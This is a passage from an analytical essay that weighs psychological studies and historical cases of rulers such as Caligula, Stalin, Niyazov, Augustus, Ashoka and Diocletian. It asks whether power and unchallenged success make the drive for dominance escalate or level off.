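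Jordan and Mahadevan used a statistical model that separates each student's usual level from the ups and downs around it. A coefficient of 0.35 means that when a student was one standard deviation above her usual level on one measure, she tended to be 0.35 standard deviations above her usual level on another measure two weeks later. They measured grandiose narcissism with two questionnaires, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) and the Five-Factor Narcissism Inventory (FFNI), which gave different results. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

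| Higher than usual | Predicted two weeks later | NPI | FFNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling respected | Narcissism | 0.04 | 0.35* |
| Narcissism | Feeling respected | 0.11 | 0.21* |
| Desire for status | Narcissism | 0.16* | 0.09 |
| Narcissism | Desire for status | 0.15* | 0.11 |
| Feeling accepted | Narcissism | −0.19* | −0.06 |

Narcissism and feeling respected predicted rises in each other on the FFNI, as did narcissism and the desire for status on the NPI. Students who felt more accepted than usual later became less narcissistic, but only on the NPI. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Jordan and Mahadevan also point out that students answered the NPI according to how they felt "right now", whereas the FFNI did not specify a period. In *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status* (2026), Jordan told Dolan that the findings should be considered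 preliminary.

Escalation also requires that having status makes people want more of it. The study did not test this directly, because no model included both having status and wanting it. Only one measure connected the two indirectly. Students who felt more respected than usual later scored higher on antagonistic narcissism, which includes entitlement and a willingness to exploit people (0.12), and students who scored higher on it went on to want more status (0.21). Multiplying these gives 0.025, so a large rise in respect would increase the desire for status by a fortieth of a standard deviation after four weeks. Even this small effect may be partly due to chance, because the study estimated 126 effects of this kind and found about 20 significant, when chance alone would produce about six.

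The loop on the FFNI is also too weak to escalate. If a student feels one unit more respected than usual, two weeks later she still feels 0.17 units more respected, and her narcissism is 0.35 units above its usual level. After another two weeks, she feels only 0.10 units more respected than usual, of which 0.07 come from the extra narcissism (0.35 × 0.21) and 0.03 are left over from the original feeling. Both effects would have to be more than three times as strong for the loop to sustain itself. On the NPI, a joint rise in narcissism and the desire for status shrinks by about half every two weeks.

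An undefeated agent would receive new boosts before the old ones faded. If the student gained another unit of respect every two weeks, the FFNI coefficients imply that her feeling of respect would level off about 1.3 units above its usual level, and her narcissism about half a unit above. This leveling off matches the fixed-addition version of the ratchet model. However, in the statistical model, a student's usual level is fixed throughout the study. If success raised that level over ten years, a four-week study could not detect it.

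Averages for the whole group changed very little. On five-point scales, the students' feeling of being respected rose from 3.17 to 3.26 over the three surveys, and their desire for status fell from 3.11 to 3.08. Students high in antagonistic narcissism were more likely to drop out after the first survey, so the people most likely to escalate may be missing from the results.

Other people can also slow the loop. Jordan and Mahadevan cite a study of 94 people in discussion groups, in which the more narcissistic members gained status at first and then lost it over four months, presumably because the others tired of them. But a ruler whom people obey out of fear can keep his position for decades even if they are tired of him.

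Mahadevan and colleagues ran a diary study with much shorter intervals. They sent 415 people a survey every day for ten days, though participants completed only about five on average. In each survey, participants reported whether any of seven signs of status had occurred that day, such as receiving recognition or having an important role in a group. They also rated how well words such as "vain", "arrogant" and "selfish" described them.

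People were slightly more narcissistic on days when they had more status (a correlation of about 0.10), but not on days when they felt more accepted. On days with all seven signs, narcissism was only 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale than on days with none, while self-esteem was 1.82 points higher on an eight-point scale.

People also behaved more assertively on high-status days, for example by taking the lead in planning something. Mahadevan and colleagues interpret this as status motivating people to seek more status. Narcissism accounted for less than 1 per cent of the link between status and assertiveness, and self-esteem for about a sixth. Assertiveness may also raise status, since someone who takes charge of a meeting is more likely to receive recognition for it. An exploratory analysis found no effects from one day to the next. Effects too small to detect the next day could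 still build up over weeks, but the diary provides no evidence of this.

### Getting used to prestige

In the moving-setpoint model, demands rise because people get used to what they have. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (2007), Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch tested whether people get used to income and status, using surveys that followed 7,812 West Germans between 1984 and 2000. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The researchers measured status by occupational prestige, on a scale from 1 to 90. For example, a self-employed person in business services scored 78, and one who ran a food shop scored 44.

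People's satisfaction suggests that they got used to higher income but not to higher prestige. A 50 per cent rise in income increased satisfaction by about 0.09 points in the first year, but only 0.03 points of that gain remained after four more years. A 50 per cent rise in prestige increased satisfaction by about 0.06 points at first, and the gain had grown to 0.09 points after four years.

The result for prestige is less certain than the result for income. When Di Tella and colleagues followed the effects for three years instead of four, the benefit of prestige stayed about the same instead of growing. Prestige had not changed in 81 per cent of yearly observations, so there were fewer changes to study. The researchers also simulated data in which people got used to income and prestige equally. In 95 per cent of the simulations, the later effects of prestige added up to between −0.25 and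 0.11. The figure from the real data, 0.08, is also in that range, so people may get used to prestige too.

Supporters of left-wing parties got used to a higher income but kept benefiting from a more prestigious job, while supporters of right-wing parties showed roughly the opposite pattern. So even if the average result is correct, it may not apply to everyone.

If people set their targets by what they are used to but do not get used to higher rank, their targets would not rise after a promotion, and one promotion could satisfy them for good. But lasting pleasure from a promotion also gives people more reason to seek the next one than pleasure that fades in a few years. A surgeon may enjoy her position for twenty years and still apply to run the hospital. Di Tella and colleagues measured satisfaction, not ambition, so their study cannot show which of these happens.

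### People with no ceiling

For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they wanted in it. They presented the choice as a lottery with equal odds for every prize so that participants wouldn't think about the work or crime needed to get the money, as Bain explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022). The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

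Fewer than a quarter of people chose the maximum, $100 billion, though everyone should have done so if everyone's wants were unlimited. The share ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Those who chose the maximum tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept large differences in power.

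For most people, this looks like a fixed target, although $10 million is far more than most of them will ever have. Someone who reached it might then want $100 million. Bain found that socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference to whether people's wants were limited. This is weak evidence against a target that rises with wealth, because the survey probably included few people who already had $10 million. The choice of $100 billion is also ambiguous. People who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, but they did not rank helping others higher among their values.

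The economist Richard Easterlin had reached a different conclusion using American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more of these goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes grew. Their setpoint moves in the same way as that of the king who always wants 2 units more tribute than he is used to.

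Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full set of 11,865 people. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain says that Easterlin had used selected subsets of the data and sometimes substituted education for income. However, the survey listed only ten goods, so people who owned all ten appeared satisfied even if they wanted something else, such as a yacht. On more general questions, only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

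A minority without a ceiling can make an average misleading. If 80 people want $10 million each and 20 people want $100 billion each, the average is about $20 billion, 2,000 times what most of them want. Averages of change over time can mislead in the same way. If one person in five followed the version of the ratchet model in which the drive grows 117-fold over 50 wins, and the other four never changed, the group's average drive would grow about 24-fold. A researcher who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that winning makes most people insatiable.

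The minority without a ceiling would also be more common at the top of any organisation where getting there takes repeated promotions. Suppose the 80 people with a ceiling and the 20 without one join the same company. At each of five promotions, half of the remaining people with a ceiling decide they have enough power and stop, while everyone else carries on. Only two or three of the 80 reach the top, along with all 20 of the others, who now make up almost 90 per cent of the group. Senior people would want power far more than junior people do, although nobody's desire had grown. Leaders are therefore a poor guide to what power does to an ordinary person, unless researchers can compare them with how they were before they took office.

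### Leaders who change in office

The best-known claim that power changes leaders comes from David Owen, a physician who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. In *Hubris syndrome* (2009), they described a pattern of behaviour that they thought some leaders acquire after years of great power, especially with overwhelming success and few constraints, which are close to the conditions of an agent that never loses.

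Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs, and a leader needs at least three for the diagnosis. Most of the signs overlap with those of recognised personality disorders, particularly narcissistic personality disorder. They include seeing the world mainly as a place to exercise power and seek glory, and having contempt for other people's advice. Five are specific to the syndrome, and at least one of these must be present:

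- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- using the royal "we"
- being certain of vindication by history or God
- being restless, reckless and impulsive
- letting a belief in the moral rightness of a plan override its cost and practicality

They then reviewed the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years, about three dozen people, and judged that five had developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. Others had some of the traits but also an illness that might explain them. Owen told The Psychologist that the syndrome is confined to people without mental illness. According to Hektoen International, he found hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought that Roosevelt also had bipolar disorder, and he found no sign of the syndrome in Truman, Eisenhower, Ford or Reagan.

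If the five diagnoses are right, only about one leader in seven changed in this way, though all had reached the highest office in their country. Prime ministers and presidents face elections, rivals and a hostile press, so the proportion might be higher among rulers who face none of these.

Owen and Davidson also believed that the syndrome usually goes away. Owen said in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2011) that it "tends to fade as power passes away from the individual". That would fit a ratchet whose effects wear off once the victories stop. But someone without power has little chance to show many of the signs. A retired prime minister cannot recklessly start a war or overrule his cabinet, so he might appear to have recovered even if his character had not changed. Owen also said in the speech that only about half of people with narcissistic personality disorder still have the diagnosis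 when doctors examine them again, so some leaders might have improved without losing power.

Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, argues that hubris syndrome deserves its own diagnosis because it appears after someone has gained substantial power or had overwhelming success, whereas personality disorders typically begin in late adolescence or early adulthood. The argument depends on knowing what the leader was like beforehand, which usually nobody measured. Biographers who know how a career ended may also notice arrogance in the later years that they would have overlooked in the earlier ones. *Power and Autistic Traits*, a paper on whether power makes people less attentive to others, suggests, as a compromise, that power often strengthens tendencies that were already stronger than average.

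Ageing, exhaustion, illness and flattery could produce similar behaviour. Advisers who have disagreed with a leader often leave, so a prime minister in her tenth year may hear less criticism than in her first and make worse decisions even if her personality has not changed. Most of the 14 signs concern confidence and judgement, and a leader can become sure that history will vindicate him without wanting more power.

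### Pronouns in Parliament

Records of leaders' speech exist from before and after they gained power, and leaders do not choose every pronoun with care. In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014), Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, including Owen, compared the parliamentary speech of Thatcher and Blair, who had been diagnosed with the syndrome, with that of John Major, who had not. They looked for words that became more or less common over each prime minister's time in office. They also measured how unpredictable their word choice was, on the theory that an impulsive speaker is harder to predict.

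"I", "me" and "sure" were among the words whose use increased most in Blair's speeches. Thatcher's and Blair's language became less predictable during periods when they were supposedly hubristic, although predictability fluctuated for Major as well as for them. Thatcher and Blair also used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did at any time.

The last result is not evidence of a change, because Thatcher and Blair differed from Major throughout their time in office, as one would expect if they had always spoken that way. Also, a rise in "I" and a preference for "we" both count as signs of hubris, so almost any unusual use of pronouns could support the diagnosis. The topics a prime minister discusses change too, and a leader who has to defend an unpopular war week after week will probably say "I" and "sure" more often, whether or not power has affected him.

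With three speakers, the study cannot separate the effects of hubris from differences in party, period or personal style. Later researchers have looked for these markers in other leaders, as in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (2022), which examined the spontaneous speech of Hungarian prime ministers. For a convincing test, researchers would need to fix the word list in advance, apply it to many leaders without knowing who had the diagnosis, and include speeches from before the leaders took office. Even this would measure how leaders talk, which may have little to do with how much more power they want.

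### How personal rule grows

Dictators are closer to an unchallenged agent than prime ministers are, and political scientists have followed many more of them. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measured how far power in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 belonged to one person instead of a party or a group of officers. Their index combines eight indicators, including whether the dictator personally controls the security services, chooses who gets high office, and decides which officers are promoted. They scored each year separately, so they could track whether power became more or less personal under the same dictator.

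They describe the growth of personal rule as a series of bargains between a dictator and the people who helped him take power. Each time he takes something from them without being punished, such as control of the secret police, he becomes stronger and they find it harder to resist the next step. Much depends on how united these supporters are. A disciplined party that existed before the takeover can usually restrain him, but a divided group of officers often cannot.

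This ratchet increases a dictator's power but, like the upward spiral in power basis theory, it doesn't require a growing drive. A dictator who wanted total control from the first day would still have to take it gradually, as his colleagues became weaker.

Comparing long-serving dictators with new ones can exaggerate how much personal power dictators gain over time, because those who fail to gather power are more likely to lose office and drop out of the data. Suppose that 100 dictators take office, half scoring 0.2 and half scoring 0.6 on an index of personal power from 0 to 1, and that no score ever changes. If 20 per cent of the weaker dictators and 5 per cent of the stronger ones lose office each year, about 5 of the weaker and 30 of the stronger are left after ten years. The average score of those in office has then risen from 0.40 to 0.54, only because more of the weaker dictators have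 lost office.

Following each dictator separately avoids this mistake but leaves another. A dictator who takes too much too soon may provoke a coup in his second year, so the records of long reigns contain mostly those who were cautious or lucky. The survivors will seem more moderate than dictators in general if the greediest fall early, and greedier if the cautious do. Nobody can work out the size of this bias without knowing what the fallen dictators would have done next.

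The index also has a maximum. A dictator who already controls the army, the party and every appointment cannot score higher, so his score levels off whether he is content or wants to conquer his neighbours. The index does not measure what he does after that point, which is the most relevant evidence about an agent with no rivals left.

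## Histories of rulers with no rival left

An absolute ruler who has removed his last rival at home is the closest human case to an agent that nobody can challenge. Chronicles, edicts and archives record what some of these rulers demanded from year to year, which gives evidence of how a drive for dominance changes once no rivals remain.

Rulers are still a misleading guide to an agent that never loses. Even the most powerful slept, fell ill and relied on armed guards who could turn on them, and most had supporters who could have deposed them by acting together. A tyrant who makes everyone kneel may enjoy it more each year, or he may be checking for disloyalty, so it helps to know whether he made a new demand after a victory, a scare or an offer from a courtier.

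### Caligula

Caligula became the third Roman emperor in 37 CE, aged 24. He inherited the position from Tiberius without having won a war or defeated a rival. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 59*, he began modestly. He promised to share power with the senators, forbade images of himself and asked the senate to cancel a decree of sacrifices to his Fortune. Yet in a single day he took honours that Augustus, the first emperor, had accepted reluctantly and one at a time over a long reign. Later he ordered temples and sacrifices to himself as a god, and held out his hand or foot for senators to kiss. Officers of his own guard killed him in January 41.

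Suetonius writes in *The Life of Caligula*, 22–26, that Caligula overheard some visiting kings arguing at dinner about which of them was the noblest, and shouted that there should be one lord and one king. He nearly put on a crown. When someone reminded him that he already ranked above kings, he began to claim that he was divine. If the story is true, his target rose with his position, as in the moving-setpoint model.

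Honours did not seem to please Caligula for long. Cassius Dio writes that small ones annoyed him because they implied a slight, and great ones because they seemed to leave nothing further to receive. He also disliked the idea that the senators could grant him anything, since granting a favour implies a higher rank than receiving one, so no vote of the senate could satisfy him. But he didn't demand worship from everyone equally. When a shoemaker from Gaul laughed at him for dressing up as Jupiter and called him a humbug, Caligula let him go unharmed. A quarrel with the senators would explain this difference, but a general hunger for worship would not.

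The writers who recorded all this had reasons to make Caligula look bad. Suetonius was born about thirty years after Caligula died, and Cassius Dio, himself a senator, wrote about 150 years after. Van Nispen (2025), in *Caligula’s Adhocratic Leadership*, quotes the Roman historian Tacitus, who complained that historians falsified their accounts of these emperors out of fear while they lived and out of hatred after they died. Caligula's successor, Claudius, also benefited if people blamed Caligula's murder on his madness rather than on the way emperors ruled. Van Nispen also cites the historian John Balsdon, who found no official cult of Caligula in the coins and inscriptions of Rome. But not all the stories were invented later. Philo of Alexandria, who led a Jewish delegation to Caligula, wrote with horror about a plan to put the emperor's image in the temple at Jerusalem.

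The historian Aloys Winterling reads the same stories as politics. Augustus had concealed his power by treating the senators politely, as equals. Winterling thinks Caligula wanted to make them admit that they were his servants. Kirsch (2012), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, gives the example of Caligula's supposed plan to make his horse consul, the highest office a senator could hope for. Winterling takes this as a joke about the senators' lifelong ambitions. Kirsch is not fully convinced, and argues that the Romans' obedience doesn't show that Caligula was sane, since Hitler's followers obeyed plainly mad orders to the end. Gowers (2012), in *The emperor crying out for redemption*, thinks that seeing the emperor as a satirist understates how deeply such behaviour alienated people. She adds that the urge to venerate him began with his subjects.

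Fear seems to explain more of the change in Caligula than victory does. In 39, he told the senators that they had helped to kill Tiberius's victims and that they hated him too, and he brought back trials for treason. The next day they thanked him for his mercy and voted annual sacrifices to it. Van Nispen finds signs of opposition among the elite around this time, but little evidence of an organised plot. Money also mattered. According to Cassius Dio, Caligula had emptied a treasury of at least 2.3 billion sesterces by his second year, and he later had rich men killed for their property.

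It is still uncertain why Caligula changed. National Geographic's *Was Caligula mad—or just misunderstood?* quotes the historian Anthony Barrett, who attributes the change to the pressure that governing put on an untrained young man. If deference counts as a win, each win may also have strengthened Caligula's drive for dominance, since the senate gave way to him almost every time it met. But the senators offered most when they were most frightened, so the threats and the deference grew together, and we can't separate their effects using the chronicles.

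### Stalin after 1945

Joseph Stalin had killed or silenced his rivals in the Soviet leadership before the Second World War, and in 1945 his armies took Berlin. The American ambassador Averell Harriman recalled telling him that this must be very gratifying. Stalin answered that Tsar Alexander had got to Paris. He may have been joking, but that year his government demanded territory from Turkey and bases on the straits that lead out of the Black Sea. In 1946 he kept troops in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, and in 1948 he blockaded the western part of Berlin. Other states resisted each of these moves, and he withdrew from Iran within months, lifted the blockade in 1949 and never got the bases.

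At home, where nobody could resist, Stalin went further. He took the title of Generalissimo in June 1945 and a year later sent Georgy Zhukov, his most celebrated marshal, to a minor command in Odessa. In 1949 gifts for his seventieth birthday filled a Moscow museum. In 1950 his security police shot several leading officials in the "Leningrad affair", among them the head of economic planning. In October 1952 he denounced Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, who had served him for decades, before the party's Central Committee. In January 1953, two months before his death, the newspapers accused a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering Soviet leaders.

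Whether Stalin's drive for dominance escalated depends on what one measures. His police executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and far fewer in any year after the war. But the labour camps and colonies held more prisoners in the early 1950s than ever before, about 2.5 million, and praise of Stalin had become more extravagant.

Stalin's greatest victory came just before the new demands, as the ratchet model would predict, but so did several reasons for him to be afraid. The United States had used atomic bombs in August 1945. Millions of Soviet soldiers had seen that people in the countries they occupied lived better than they did. Stalin fell seriously ill that autumn, and the men around him began to think about who would succeed him. Zhukov's fame came from the victory but also threatened Stalin, so his demotion fits both the ratchet model and an explanation based on fear.

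Stalin's subordinates supplied much of the praise. One of them, Lazar Kaganovich, promoted the word "Stalinism", which others in the leadership found distasteful. Stalin sometimes objected to the praise. In 1938 he advised a children's publisher to burn a book of flattering stories about his childhood. But in a 1956 speech denouncing Stalin, his successor Nikita Khrushchev said that Stalin had edited his own official biography and added a sentence about his complete lack of vanity. Khrushchev also said that in 1951 Stalin had signed an order for a monument to himself on the Volga–Don canal, and later one supplying 33 tons of copper for it. Khrushchev had praised Stalin as loudly as anyone and had strong reasons to blame him once he was dead, but an order Stalin signed is better evidence of what he wanted than praise written by other people.

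### Niyazov

Saparmurat Niyazov never had to fight for power. Moscow made him head of the Communist Party in Turkmenistan in 1985, and when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 he was already president. He stood unopposed in 1992 and won 99.5 per cent of the vote. In 1993 he became "Türkmenbaşy", the head of the Turkmens, and a port on the Caspian Sea took the same name. In 1998 he put up a 75-metre arch in the capital, topped with a gilded statue of himself that turned to face the sun. At the end of 1999 the parliament let him stay president for life.

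He then extended his control to everyday life. In 2001 he published the *Ruhnama*, a book of history and moral advice that pupils had to study and learner drivers had to know for their test. In August 2002 he renamed the months, naming January after himself and April after his mother. He banned opera and ballet, and later banned recorded music at concerts and public events. In 2006, the last year of his life, he said that anyone who read the *Ruhnama* three times would go to heaven.

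Foreign newspapers loved such stories, which is a reason to treat them with caution. Victoria University of Wellington's *cult of personality*, a page about research on such leaders, notes that people abroad may invent some of the absurd flattery. But the statue, the book and the law on the months did exist.

Victory over a rival does not explain these demands, since Niyazov ran for election unopposed. Fear explains some of them. His government said gunmen fired on his motorcade in November 2002, and mass arrests followed. But the statue, the book and the new month names all came before the attack. He may have felt threatened earlier, because a former foreign minister had broken with him in 2001, but renaming April seems unlikely to have protected him.

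Niyazov told foreign journalists that he disliked seeing his portrait everywhere but that the public wanted it. This sounds like an excuse, since he had the power to abolish opera and could presumably have had the portraits taken down. Events after his death make his explanation slightly more plausible. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, restored the old names of the months and moved the arch out of the city centre, but by 2015 the capital had a new gilded statue of Berdimuhamedow on a horse. The country could have had two rulers in a row with the same unusual appetite by chance, but it is more likely that the court and the gas money behind it would have produced a cult around almost anyone who did not stop it.

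### Augustus after Actium

Augustus, then called Octavian, defeated the fleet of Mark Antony and Cleopatra at Actium on 2 September 31 BCE. Burden-Strevens, in *The Agrippa-Maecenas Debate*, defends the ancient view that the battle was a milestone on the way from republic to monarchy. Antony and Cleopatra were dead within a year, which left Octavian, at 32, with no rival in the Roman world. He ruled it for another 43 years.

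After Actium, Augustus sought less power and honor in several ways. He cut the army from about 60 legions to 28. In 22 BCE he refused the office of dictator, although a crowd begged him to take it. In his own account of his reign, he says he melted down about eighty silver statues of himself and spent the money on gifts to the temple of Apollo. He also killed far fewer of his opponents. At twenty he had joined Antony in publishing lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward, but he did nothing like that after Actium.

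In *On Clemency*, the philosopher Seneca, who taught the emperor Nero, contrasted the young Augustus with the older one. As a young man, Augustus was hot-tempered and did things he later hated to remember. When he was past forty, he learned that a nobleman named Cinna was plotting to kill him. His wife Livia pointed out that executing earlier plotters had only produced new ones, and suggested he try mercy. Augustus pardoned Cinna and later made him consul, and according to Seneca nobody plotted against him again.

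Seneca gave two explanations for Augustus's turn to mercy. In the story about Cinna, Augustus adopts mercy as a policy because it works. But Seneca also remarked that Augustus became merciful only after the bloodshed at Actium and elsewhere, and he refused to call tired cruelty mercy. This second explanation describes something like satiation. Neither is neutral evidence, because Seneca wanted to flatter Nero, then about eighteen, by telling him that he was already kinder than Augustus had been at that age.

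Fear can also explain the modesty. Senators had murdered Augustus's adoptive father, Julius Caesar, when he seemed to be making himself king. *Flattery Inflation* (2011), an essay by the political scientist Xavier Márquez, argues that Augustus lived in a fairly small house and let the senate appear to govern because any sign of kingship would have united the senators against him. He kept control of most of the legions throughout. He may have wanted at least as much power as Caligula did and been better at hiding it.

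Augustus also kept conquering. His generals took northern Spain, the Alps and much of the Balkans, and pushed into Germany until 9 CE, when German tribes destroyed three legions in the Teutoburg Forest. He left his successor advice to keep the empire within its existing frontiers. His demands on foreigners levelled off only after that defeat, forty years later than his demands on Roman senators.

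### Ashoka after Kalinga

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent from about 268 to 232 BCE. Eight years after his consecration he conquered Kalinga, a region on the east coast. In his thirteenth major rock edict, he reported that his forces deported 150,000 people and killed 100,000, and that many times that number died. He said that he felt remorse and now valued conquest by *dhamma*, roughly moral conduct, above conquest by force. He also said he hoped that his sons and great-grandsons would not think of making new conquests.

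As far as anyone knows, Ashoka fought no more wars of conquest in the three decades he ruled after taking Kalinga. This is hard to reconcile with the ratchet model, because Kalinga was a complete victory and it seems to have put him off conquest. He does not seem to have stopped because he was content, either. He wrote about the suffering he had caused, and never wrote that he had enough land.

Ashoka did not give Kalinga back, and he left the edict expressing his remorse out of the inscriptions he put up there. In the same edict, he warned the forest peoples on his borders that he still had the power to punish them despite his remorse. He also had little left to gain from conquest, since the remaining independent kingdoms in the far south were small and distant. He extended his influence through *dhamma* instead. He appointed officials to promote it among his subjects, restricted the killing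 of animals and claimed to have spread his teaching as far as the Greek kings of Egypt and Macedonia. His desire for territory stopped growing, but he made more demands on his subjects' private behaviour than most conquerors do.

### Diocletian's abdication

Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284 CE, after half a century in which soldiers had made and killed emperors every few years. He made himself more remote than his predecessors by wearing jewelled robes, associating himself with Jupiter, and expecting visitors to prostrate themselves and kiss the hem of his cloak. In 301 he tried to cap the prices of goods and services from wheat to haircuts, with death as the penalty for overcharging, and in 303 he began a persecution of Christians. He abdicated on 1 May 305 and retired to a palace in what is now Split, on the Dalmatian coast. When former colleagues urged him to return three years later,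 he reportedly told them that they wouldn't ask if they could see the vegetables he had planted.

The story about Diocletian's vegetables comes from a Roman summary written about ninety years later, but his abdication is certain, and few absolute rulers have done anything like it. He had been seriously ill the winter before. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated him, claimed that his junior colleague Galerius bullied him into resigning. But Diocletian had begun sharing power long before he was ill. He took a co-emperor in 286 and two junior emperors in 293, because one man could not defend every frontier and watch every general.

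Diocletian abdicated in 305, which would have been very hard for a man whose need for deference had grown each time someone bowed to him. Until then his demands had looked a little like Caligula's, with prostration, divine associations and intrusive laws. The ceremony probably had a practical purpose, because soldiers find it easier to kill a comrade than a ruler they seldom see and must approach on their knees.

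### Praise that loses its value

In Márquez's theory of flattery inflation, a ruler's subjects raise the level of praise by competing with one another. Winterling had used the phrase about Roman senators, and *Flattery Inflation* turns it into a general mechanism. The emperor could make any senator rich or have him killed, so each tried to look especially loyal by informing on the others or praising the emperor more than they did. Once everyone used a compliment, it no longer distinguished anyone. Senators then needed bigger compliments, and those who kept using the old ones began to look disloyal.

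Suppose every courtier tries each year to be 10 per cent more flattering than the previous year's average. After twenty years, praise is nearly seven times as extravagant, although the courtiers are no more loyal and the ruler is no vainer. The courtiers rank in the same order as at the start. They are all worse off, since each new compliment lowers them further beneath the ruler, but whoever stopped first would lose rank.

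Tiberius is the best evidence that praise of a ruler can grow against his wishes. He detested flattery, banned the senate from voting certain honours and moved to the island of Capri. Márquez says the ban worked about as well as price controls, which do not remove the cause of inflation. Tiberius was also bad at hinting what he wanted, so senators kept making mistakes and denouncing each other for them. If praise rose under a man who hated it, its growth under Stalin or Niyazov is weak evidence that either of them craved more each year.

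A ruler may also encourage the inflation of flattery for reasons other than vanity. On this account, Caligula took the senators at their word in the third year of his reign. Those who said he was like a god had to worship him, and those who invited him to dinner had to ruin themselves to entertain him. This humiliated the senators and made it harder for them to conspire, because nobody could tell what anybody else really thought. Caligula could then give orders without caring about their dignity, and this worked until his own guards killed him.

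Extravagant praise can also give a ruler information. *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* argues that differences in how far people will go in praising him indicate how strongly they support him, although the extravagance has to rise in small steps. Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, model a court in which insincere praise is less unpleasant for people who are loyal or unscrupulous, and a dictator can use both kinds of people in different jobs. By the time officials were calling the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu "the Giant of the Carpathians", one of several such titles that Inside Story lists, he probably learned very little about any one of them from the phrase.

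Flattery inflation best explains demands that courtiers can anticipate, such as titles, statues and votes of thanks. It explains less well the actions that a ruler has to start himself. The blockade of Berlin was probably not proposed by a courtier competing to please Stalin, and competition among flatterers cannot have made Caligula spend his treasury.

### Dictators who want enough and dictators who want more

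The economist Ronald Wintrobe offered an explanation that does not depend on courtiers. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), he assumed that dictators stay in power through both repression and loyalty, which they buy with jobs, money and popular policies. He distinguished between tinpots, who want only enough power to stay in office and spend everything else on palaces, cars and foreign bank accounts, and totalitarians, who want as much power over the population as they can get.

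Tinpot and totalitarian rulers respond in opposite ways when their people become more loyal. Suppose a tinpot needs 10 units of power to keep his office and gets 6 from loyalty and 4 from the police. The price of his country's gas rises, he raises wages, and loyalty goes up to 8. He now needs only 2 units from the police, so he dismisses some of them and spends the money on himself. A totalitarian adds police until any more would lose him as much power through resentment as they gained him through fear. When his people become more loyal, he can repress them more before he reaches that point, so he does.

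A totalitarian of this kind can escalate for years even though his desire for power never changes. Victory in 1945 made Stalin more popular than ever, and Wintrobe's model predicts more repression in that case. This prediction fits the growth of the camps better than the fall in executions. A tinpot dictator resembles an agent with a fixed target, because he levels off once he is safe and becomes harsher only if his people turn against him.

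It is difficult to classify a ruler without looking at how he behaved, and using his type to explain that behavior is then circular. Niyazov could pass for either type. Like a tinpot, he had gas revenue, marble buildings and a quiet life, but a man who wants only to stay in office and enjoy himself has no need to tell drivers what to read. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Wintrobe allowed all dictators to value both power and consumption, in different proportions. A fairer test would use a change that the dictator did not cause, such as a jump in world oil prices, and record whether repression rose or fell afterwards.

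### The six compared

| Ruler | Security | Rivals | Courtiers | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula | Murdered in his fourth year | Hostile senators, some relatives | Senators competing to praise him | Huge treasury, soon spent |
| Stalin | Died in office | None open at home, the United States abroad | Frightened lieutenants | Large industrial state, badly damaged by war |
| Niyazov | Died in office, one reported attack | Exiled former ministers | Officials and a parliament that proposed honours | Natural gas |
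| Augustus | Several plots, died aged 75 | None after 30 BCE | Senate offered more than he took | The wealth of Egypt |
| Ashoka | Little known | No equal among his neighbours | Little known | Most of the subcontinent |
| Diocletian | Ill, wary of his generals | Usurpers in Britain and Egypt, both defeated | Strict ceremony | Heavily taxed empire |

None of the four conditions separates the rulers whose demands kept growing from those whose demands leveled off. Augustus faced several plots and became milder, while Stalin, who faced no serious plot that historians know of, kept arresting people. A lack of foreign rivals made Niyazov neither more of a conqueror nor modest at home. All the rulers whose courts we know well had flatterers. Wealth cannot be the reason either, because Augustus was far richer than Caligula and asked the senators for less.

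Augustus, Ashoka and Diocletian, the rulers who stopped, had all won wars against serious opponents, while Caligula and Niyazov had won nothing. The ratchet model predicts the opposite. Perhaps men who have fought for power know better what it takes to win and how easily they could lose it, or perhaps they have less to prove. Stalin does not fit this pattern, however, and it is easy to find other conquerors who never chose to stop, such as Alexander the Great, who turned back in India only when his army refused to go further. Six famous cases can suggest explanations, but they cannot show how common either course is.

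The rulers who stopped also stopped in different areas. Augustus treated the senate with restraint while his armies went on conquering. Ashoka gave up conquest and began supervising his subjects' morals. Diocletian gave up office altogether, after twenty years of growing ceremony. If a single drive had reached its target, one would expect every kind of demand to level off at the same time, and this did not happen with any of the three.

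### Which rulers people remember

Historians and their readers are more interested in rulers whose demands kept growing than in rulers who governed quietly. Suppose that 100 men have held absolute power, and only 10 of them became steadily more demanding. If 80 per cent of those 10 become famous, but only 5 per cent of the other 90 do, then about 12 are famous, and nearly two-thirds of them are rulers who became more demanding. Someone who knew only the famous ones would think that absolute power usually makes rulers more demanding. Some rulers who stopped are also famous, but mostly because stopping was so unusual for someone already so well known.

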